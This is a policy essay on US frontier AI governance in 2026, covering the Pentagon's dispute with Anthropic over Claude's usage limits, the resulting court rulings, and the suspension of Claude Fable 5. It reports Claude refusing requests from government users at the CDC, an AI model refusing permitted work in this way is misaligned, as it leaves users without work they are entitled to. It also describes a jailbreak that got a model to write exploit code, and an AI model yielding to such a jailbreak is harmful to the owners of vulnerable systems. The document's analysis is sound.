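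Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models, partly because compute thresholds quickly go out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold eventually reaches smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Rules for large companies avoid this problem, but Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video startup Argil, objects that regulation aimed at labs with large legal teams lets those labs write the rules and keep out newcomers. His objection is strongest for a startup about to grow large enough to be covered. Smaller startups would benefit from the rules, since only their biggest competitors would bear the cost.

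A law captured by the labs would probably also protect them from lawsuits and stricter state laws. Amodei asked for neither, which is evidence against capture even if one doesn't trust him. Under Ball's proposal, by contrast, labs could choose oversight by private bodies that the government authorizes, and in return they would get protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. That could be a sensible bargain, but it gives the companies something valuable. OpenAI's position is harder to classify, because it asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws in March 2025 but endorsed several of California's bills in 2026.

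Inspectors who depend on the labs for money are another warning sign. Anthropic hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. Even an honest auditor may hesitate to offend a client paying that much. A law could reduce the problem by charging labs a fee and letting an agency assign the evaluators. The blogger thezvi, who supports strong regulation, doubts that Anthropic or OpenAI has given its embedded evaluators all the access it promised, partly because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. Weak inspection would make the rules easy for the labs to meet while still letting them advertise government approval.

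Restrictions on open-weight models would be the hardest case to judge. They would remove some of the labs' cheapest competitors, which Stigler's theory predicts the labs would want. They could also be a reasonable precaution, since nobody can recall a dangerous model after people have downloaded it. Evidence that an open model gave attackers substantial new abilities would support the safety argument. A ban that also covered far less capable models would look more like protection from competition.

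An accusation of regulatory capture matters to a member of Congress even if it is false, because opponents can describe a vote for safety rules as a favor to a $2 trillion company. A bill would be easier to defend if it clearly exempted small companies and required inspectors the labs do not choose. The labs' reaction to such a bill would also be more informative than another essay.

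## Military need and the Anthropic dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, spent much of 2026 fighting these two limits, while politicians argued over what limits to place on AI labs.

### Why a dependent buyer cares who runs a lab

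A military that has built a product into its intelligence work and war planning can't quickly switch to another seller if it dislikes the terms. The Cairo Review predicts that governments will oppose a supplier's veto more forcefully once they cannot do without that supplier's model.

A buyer in this position has three choices. Let *V* be the value of the product without limits, *R* the value that the seller's limits remove, *A* the value of the best alternative, *S* the cost of switching and *C* the cost of forcing the seller to comply, including lawsuits and lost goodwill:

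Accept the limits: *V* − *R*

Switch to a rival: *A* − *S*

Compel the seller: *V* − *C*

The table uses invented numbers, with *V* at 100, *S* at 10 and *C* at 30.

| Situation | Accept | Switch | Compel | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor limits (*R* = 10), good rival (*A* = 85) | 90 | 75 | 70 | Accept |
| Serious limits (*R* = 40), good rival (*A* = 85) | 60 | 75 | 70 | Switch |
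| Serious limits (*R* = 40), poor rival (*A* = 40) | 60 | 30 | 70 | Compel |

Compelling a lab is worthwhile for a government only when the use the lab forbids matters a great deal and no other company can supply something similar. A government buying AI also depends on models that don't exist yet. At a May hearing on the dispute, Judge Gregory Katsas remarked that AI would be totally different in three months, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A military that keeps a copy of today's Claude will therefore still need Anthropic, or a competitor, for the next version.

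### Anthropic's defense work

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of what followed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025, the department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Three other American AI companies got contracts of the same size that month, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

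Military users had Claude Gov, a version with looser terms of use than the commercial product. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two bans on models already in use, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and could not change or switch off a model running on the Pentagon's systems.

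In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its objection to autonomous weapons was practical and possibly temporary, because it thought current models were too unreliable. It objected to surveillance on principle. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address.

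On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro that month, reportedly with Claude's help. Afterward, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation in a conversation with a Pentagon software supplier. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports submitted to the court by Anthropic identify the operation as the Maduro raid. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection, but defense officials had begun to doubt that they could rely on Claude.

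The Pentagon denied wanting either use that Anthropic refused to allow. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reports. If that was true, the department was fighting over who would decide about future uses, and the two bans did little to limit what it wanted to do at the time.

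### The ultimatum of February 2026

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had "many other vendors" that would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

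Lin's order points out that these threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain label and announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

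The department completed the paperwork afterward. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, although department rules assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract. That week, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

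The order to contractors threatened Anthropic far more than losing its own contract did. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but the company told the court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions" of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the consequences of working with it.

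### How OpenAI, Google and their employees reacted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". By 1 May the Pentagon had also agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho.

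A group of employees from Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting the company, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Technology trade associations, former military leaders and 149 former judges also filed briefs for Anthropic. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares the dispute to the earlier tensions over Project Maven. In 2018, Google's workers helped to end one of their own employer's contracts. The employees' brief in 2026 differed in that it defended a competitor, and it did not stop their employers from selling to the military.

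### The two supply-chain laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws at once.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Manipulating a product so as to deny, disrupt or otherwise affect how it works |
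| Usual target | Foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups | Threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, according to the dissenting judge |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority of the appeals court |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August | Lost on 25 September |

Congress wrote Section 3252 after worrying in 2010 that global supply chains exposed military networks to attack. The law lets the defense secretary skip the usual procedures for excluding a contractor, but he must first explain to Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Lin found no such explanation in Hegseth's letters to the congressional committees.

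The 2018 act also lets agencies exclude a company's products from the work of contractors and subcontractors. Neither law gives the defense secretary power over business unrelated to the government's systems.

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts. Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on 26 March. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court handling the case under the 2018 act, refused to suspend the other designation. The court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (the United States was then at war with Iran).

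In her final ruling of 27 August, Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a chance to respond beforehand and exceeded its authority under Section 3252. The government had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to models in use. It also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for ordering contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. Lin did not require the department to buy Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump's order exceeded his constitutional authority.

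The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September by two votes to one. Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, even if with "noble intentions". He cited government users whose requests Claude had refused and the confusion over the military operation. He wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage" (as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the ruling would leave contractors to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking being labeled a national security threat.

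The refusals are weak evidence about Claude's reliability in war because they happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. The risk from future models is a better argument. The department tests each new version before deploying it but may miss a refusal that occurs only in rare conditions.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that the courts' differing readings of the two laws are compatible, since the majority did not dispute Lin's view that Section 3252 requires a bad motive. The courts' accounts of why the government acted are harder to reconcile. Lin concluded that officials were punishing speech, while the majority concluded that they excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term. The timing fits either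 account, because Amodei's statement of 26 February both refused the term and publicly criticized the government.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The petition was still pending then, and the two sides had not settled.

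Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but did not let it stop those contractors from doing other business with Anthropic. The Pentagon still did not have what it had first requested, Claude without the two limits.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's argument has four steps:

1. Elected leaders decide how the armed forces fight, within the law.
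2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes over part of that decision.
3. Soldiers must know in advance that their equipment will work, and they can't negotiate with a supplier during an operation.
4. The department may therefore exclude a supplier that insists on such limits, including from its contractors' military work.

To support the third step, Michael told the court about a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the department on similar grounds. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but thinks a supplier with control over lawful military uses creates too much uncertainty.

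The first step is weaker than it sounds, because a use can be lawful without elected representatives having approved it. If Congress has never considered what AI can do with data about Americans, the department's own lawyers decide what older laws allow. The department could reply that voters, who have no power to replace Amodei, can replace the president who appoints its officials.

Anthropic's argument also has four steps:

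1. A company may choose its customers and its terms.
2. Anthropic knows how Claude fails, so the military should take its warnings about weapons seriously.
3. It stated its limits openly and offered to help the department move to another supplier.
4. The department may therefore stop buying Claude, but it may not damage the rest of the company's business.

Anthropic's knowledge of Claude gives it a stronger case for warning the military about a risk than for vetoing a use, since the military can understand a risk and still decide to take it. A company's freedom to choose its terms also matters more to the public when only a few companies make frontier models. If they all imposed the same limits, their unelected executives would be setting part of American military policy. Congress could respond with a law, but that might take years.

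Both arguments allow the department to stop buying Claude. They conflict over whether the department may also keep Claude out of its contractors' products, and neither supports Hegseth's attempt to ban all commercial dealings with Anthropic. The case for excluding Claude is strongest for software that directly supports an operation, where a refusal could lead to deaths.

### Dependence, ideology or bargaining

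The Pentagon cared about the terms because it depended on Claude. It had Claude on classified networks, gave itself six months to remove it, and used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the Pentagon could apparently do without Claude. Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply it, then chose to remove it instead.

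Some evidence suggests an ideological motive. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth mocked its "defective altruism", a play on the effective altruism movement. Trump's ban also covered civilian agencies that had no part in the military dispute, such as the housing finance regulator. Amodei told his staff that the company was suffering partly for not supporting Trump and for favoring AI regulation. But the same administration gave Anthropic its $200 million agreement in July 2025, when the company's views were well known and its terms already included the two limits.

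Bargaining best explains the sequence. Hegseth set a deadline, made two incompatible threats and carried out one of them. Michael was still exchanging draft terms the day after the formal designation. Punishing Anthropic could also discourage other labs from asking for similar limits. Lin thought the record showed two separate efforts within the government, one to reach a deal and another to punish the company in public. If she is right, there may not have been a single motive. Bargaining doesn't explain why the department kept defending the designation for months after it had signed other suppliers, unless the department valued the precedent more than a deal with Anthropic.

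### Rival suppliers and the NSA

Punishing Anthropic would disrupt the Pentagon less than punishing SpaceX, because OpenAI, Google and xAI could replace Anthropic. These rivals raised *A*, the value of the best alternative in the earlier example, and the Pentagon chose to switch. They also made a takeover less necessary, though legal obstacles may have discouraged one too.

Officials became less willing to do without Anthropic once it had a capability its rivals lacked. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and briefed senior officials on it. News reports that month indicated that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it. According to The Cairo Review, reports emerged in early June that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, presumably for future cyberattacks.

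The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose designation of Anthropic under the 2018 act was still in force. Michael said in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" and that officials were handling it across the whole government. His explanation is more consistent with dependence on Anthropic than with a real fear of sabotage, since a department that expected the company to corrupt its software would probably not want the company's most powerful hacking tool. But the reports do not include the terms the NSA agreed to, so they do not show whether it accepted Anthropic's limits.

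In an interview on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael still called the company "definitely" a supply-chain risk. He said the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" and complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development. But RedState's account of the September ruling lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic had allowed.

### Willingness to remove a limit

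To defeat Anthropic's limits, the government gave up a model that its forces were using in wartime, disrupted its contractors' work and fought two lawsuits. The same administration would not require labs to test their models for safety, even after Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for binding rules. These positions are consistent if officials mainly wanted freedom to use AI, because Anthropic's terms restricted the government, while mandatory testing could slow the whole industry. The June export rule on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 partly counts against this explanation, because officials were then willing to restrict AI when they worried about who might get it.

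The action against Anthropic was also politically easier than a safety law. Hegseth could order it without a vote in Congress, and the damage fell mainly on one company and its customers. The case is therefore weak evidence that the government would do similar damage to every lab at once, but better evidence of how officials treat a lab that openly refuses them. Other labs may have noticed that treatment. Michael's risk assessment cited Anthropic's public statements as a reason to distrust the company, and the Super Intelligence Force later chose him to design its incident-reporting process.

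## Who may hold back a dangerous model

In April 2026 a dispute began over who should have access to Anthropic's strongest models. It was separate from the earlier dispute, in which the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on a model it already had. A government has a reason to control the release of a model that can break into computer networks, even if its armed forces never use it. Over the next few months Anthropic, Amazon, the Commerce Department and the White House all influenced who could use these models, and it was unclear which of them could make the final decision.

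### Claude Mythos Preview

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Anthropic reported in April that Claude Mythos Preview had on its own found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Some had reportedly escaped human researchers for decades, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Security specialists call a flaw unknown to the software's maker a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. Attackers and defenders look for such flaws in the same way, so a model that is good at finding them helps whichever side uses it first.

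Anthropic therefore kept Mythos Preview from the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to security vendors, large technology companies and the US government, so that they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model.

These were the developer's own claims, and Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some announcements about dangerous models are partly publicity by companies that need to raise enormous sums. But British government evidence supports the general trend. In March the National Cyber Security Centre reported that in 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt, though none completed all of it.

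In the July tests of Kimi K3 by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the leading American models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack. The whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. But the simulated network was weakly defended, and the March report found that AI attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. The network tests are good evidence that frontier models can carry out a whole attack, but they aren't good evidence that the models can find unknown flaws in well-protected software.

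The Trump administration had promised to keep government out of the AI industry's way, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*, but after the Mythos announcement, officials began looking for a role in model releases. The Commerce Department published a page announcing that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary testing, then took it down soon after. According to the Cairo Review, this suggests disagreement within the government. By May, officials had drafted an executive order that would have given them access to new models up to 90 days before the developer's other partners.

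### The executive order of June 2026

The White House invited leading AI executives to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI in late May, then abruptly postponed the signing, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said on 21 May that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI (*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, binarybreakaway, 2026).

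He signed a slightly different version on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, identifies two notable changes. The signed version cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had pushed for 14, and added the commerce secretary to the list of people to consult.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) applies to "covered frontier models". The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting other officials and using a classified test of the models' cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking.

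The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model in development qualifies as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose which partners get early access.

The 30 days therefore come before the first outside partners receive the model, and they may receive it well before the public does. The order requires "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, safeguards against insiders, and limits on use and disclosure, but leaves the details to the framework. The limits on use are especially important because early access could give the NSA a new hacking tool before defenders have prepared.

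The order also states that nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal policy forum, argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without an existing or new statute. But the disclaimer covers only that section, and other provisions leave agencies' existing legal powers intact and give companies no new rights to enforce in court. The Commerce Department could still use export law against a model, and it did so ten days later.

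### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but only selected Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. Fable 5's extra safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. A jailbreak is a technique for getting around such safeguards.

The US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). They did not find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Even so, on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department restricting Fable and a second model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time,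 so it suspended access for everyone.

The letter did not give specific security concerns. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix it.

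Anthropic then ran the same tests on other models. Three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the reported jailbreak gave attackers only what they could get elsewhere.

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. The company argued that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments." It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a process set by law and based on technical facts.

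### Did the Commerce Department have the legal power?

The Commerce Department cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

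Both grounds were open to challenge. Export rules cover goods, software and technology, and the department had never treated an AI model as controlled technology. Fable's users also sent requests to the model over the internet without receiving a copy of it. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked this power.

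The worldwide scope was even harder to justify. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but found no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

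### How the suspension ended

In a 26 June letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed offline, so for four days some organizations could use the more dangerous version while customers could not use the one with stronger safeguards. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than they trusted the safeguards.

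Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, the government's own testers were less alarmed about Fable than the suspension implied.

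The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026) in Fortune. DW reports that in his letter, which Reuters saw, Lutnick tied the decision to Anthropic's promises, such as detecting and addressing security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, provide staff to work alongside government testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and supply computing power for government research.

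The government had not released evidence that would let outsiders judge the suspension. The Cairo Review considers it possible that officials had classified information about Chinese access to Mythos, but unlikely that this was the main reason for the suspension. Amazon's reported role also raises questions, because the company was a major investor in Anthropic but also developed competing models. Its researchers may simply have reported what they found.

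It is also unclear who took part in the decision. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who ran the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. According to the Cairo Review, several agencies were probably involved. Both accounts could be right if officials consulted one another informally.

### How much danger a release adds

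A simple calculation helps explain how Anthropic and the government could disagree about the same report. Holding back a model is worthwhile when:

*q* × (*H* − *H*₀) > *L*

Here *q* is the chance that attackers get past the safeguards, *H* is the damage they could do with the model, *H*₀ is the damage they could do with other tools, and *L* is what users and the company lose during the delay.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the delay costs $1 billion. If the jailbreak unlocks only abilities that other models already have, *H* − *H*₀ is close to zero, and the suspension is a mistake however easy the jailbreak is. This was Anthropic's argument. But officials might have seen the report as a sign that someone would soon unlock everything Mythos could do. If that would add $30 billion in damage, and the report raised its probability from 1 percent to 5 percent, the expected damage would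 rise from $300 million to $1.5 billion, enough to justify the delay. The decision therefore depended mainly on what the small jailbreak implied about larger ones.

A lab may also release a model too early, because it suffers only some of the damage from an attack on other people. Officials would share the blame for an attack but lose little from a delay, so they may wait too long.

After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to rate jailbreaks. Anthropic proposes rating each jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Based on Anthropic's own description, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two but perhaps high on ease of use. A shared scale could make the next dispute more factual, though the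 companies drafting it would benefit from lenient scores.

### Releases after June

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to the government and, on 26 June, released it first to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", in wording quoted by Mayer Brown. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, describes the same partners as vetted by the government in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), and says that OpenAI acted under pressure. If OpenAI needed officials to agree to the partners, rather than just notifying them, the arrangement was much closer to a licence.

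In early July, US officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with the labs, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). The White House finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to other companies.

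By October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. Conner also asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, so such a ban could exclude one of the few experienced outside testing groups.

Google's four Gemini 4 releases that autumn came within about five weeks, so any government review of them must have been quick, started early, or covered only some of the models.

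The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes speculation in late November that AI models had made mathematical discoveries that could weaken some encryption. At their meeting in early December, officials and the companies reaffirmed the government's view that the discoveries were not an immediate, widespread threat (Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*). Controlling model releases would be of limited use against this kind of danger. A lab can publish a proof without releasing the model, and the NSA had little success stopping cryptography papers in the 1970s.

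### Has the voluntary scheme become an approval system?

*What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the order a de facto preapproval regime and cited Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reached a similar conclusion and called the August framework voluntary "in name only". A White House official had denied in July that the administration approves releases.

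The two columns on the right compare the order with what companies experienced from June onward.

| Feature of an approval system | Text of the order | Practice from June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must a lab submit its model? | No | Several executives reportedly believed that officials expected it |
| Who chooses the first users? | The lab and the government together | The Commerce Department exempted Mythos 5's users; OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
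| What happens if a lab goes ahead? | No penalty | Uncertain, but officials had already used export controls once |
| Is there a deadline for a decision? | No; only early access has a limit, of 30 days | Unknown, because the framework was secret |
| Can a lab appeal? | The order creates no right to | Only through the courts, under other laws |

The evidence for an informal approval system is strong in the cases of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. Two competing labs limited their best models to particular users within the same month, and one did so without a published order. A lab that had just seen Fable 5 become unavailable would be unlikely to treat the next request as optional.

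The evidence is weaker for the period after August. The rules are secret, so they could amount to an approval system or to a loose arrangement that rarely delays anything. The clearest test would be a lab releasing a covered model despite an official objection.

The Fable case also fits the theory less well than it seems. The Commerce Department acted after the release, under a different law, against a model whose safeguards the government had helped to test. In an ordinary approval system, a company that passes review has some assurance that it may sell the product. Anthropic had cooperated in advance but received no such assurance.

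### A statute or official discretion

Supporters of a statute mainly want labs to know the rules before they spend money. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* argues that officials can now suspend an important product in private, with little warning and under criteria the public has never seen. The think tank favors quick improvements by the executive branch but warns that a later administration could undo them. A law could specify which risks count, who decides, what evidence they need and how a company can appeal.

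Predictable rules would also help users and labs. A hospital or bank that relies on a model to find flaws in its own systems needs some idea of when it might lose access. A lab that knows why officials blocked its model can fix the fault instead of having to guess what it is, as Anthropic did on 12 June.

The main arguments for giving officials discretion are speed and secrecy. New jailbreaks can appear within days of a launch, and an ordinary hearing could take months while attackers use the model. Officials may also rely on intelligence that they cannot publish without revealing how they got it. The test questions need some protection too, since a developer that knew them could train its model to score below the threshold. Congress would also struggle to write a technical threshold that stayed sensible for long.

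These arguments justify acting quickly and keeping some evidence secret, but not denying an appeal. American aviation law already allows both fast action and an appeal. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's certificate immediately in an emergency. The airline then has 48 hours to challenge the emergency finding before the National Transportation Safety Board, which must rule within five days. On the same timetable, Anthropic would have had a ruling by 19 June, eleven days before the controls ended. A court or board with security-cleared members could examine classified evidence in private.

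### The fear of an approval queue

Critics of government approval worry that a legal process could be worse than occasional intervention. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that officials who control a lab's access to its customers can demand concessions. They might first demand reasonable safety measures and later press the company to change its models' output on political topics. Published criteria and judicial review would reduce this risk, but an official could still delay an application without giving a political reason.

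A shortage of testers can also cause delays. If the government can examine two models at a time and spends 30 days on each, it can finish about 24 a year. If six labs each submit six models that year, 12 will still be waiting at the end of it, and the last of them will wait about six months. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, so labs would have good reason to submit fewer models, release weaker ones or lobby for a better place in the queue.

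A queue would be hardest on small labs, which are least able to withstand the wait. The August framework's secrecy makes it harder still, since newcomers cannot prepare for a review whose rules only their bigger competitors have seen. Cautious officials would probably also want more time to examine open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

The Food and Drug Administration had a similar backlog in the 1980s, when new drugs often waited more than two years for a decision. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Approval times fell considerably. A law on AI models could set such deadlines and let a release go ahead if officials did not object in time. But if the agency reviewing the models had too few testers, that rule would let dangerous models through unexamined.

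## Legal powers, technical staff and public ownership

In June 2026, the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market with only a letter. Forbidding a sale is one of the easier things a government can do to a company. Forcing a lab to build a product requires a law that clearly covers the order, supervising a lab requires people who understand the models, and owning a lab requires a great deal of money.

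### What the Defense Production Act allows

Three of the seven original titles of the Defense Production Act (DPA) are still in force. Title I lets the president direct private production, Title III lets the president fund more production through loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII includes the power to collect information from companies. Much of the act's recent use has involved funding. In October 2026, for example, Trump promised $150 million under the act to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

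*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Title I of the act contains powers of very different strength. A priority order requires a company to serve the government before other customers. If the army and a bank both want time on Anthropic's servers, the army gets it first, but both get the same product. Agencies issue such orders regularly. The president can also make a company accept a contract it doesn't want, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government rationed copper and aluminum this way during the Korean War but has rarely used the allocation power since, so courts have had few chances to define its limits.

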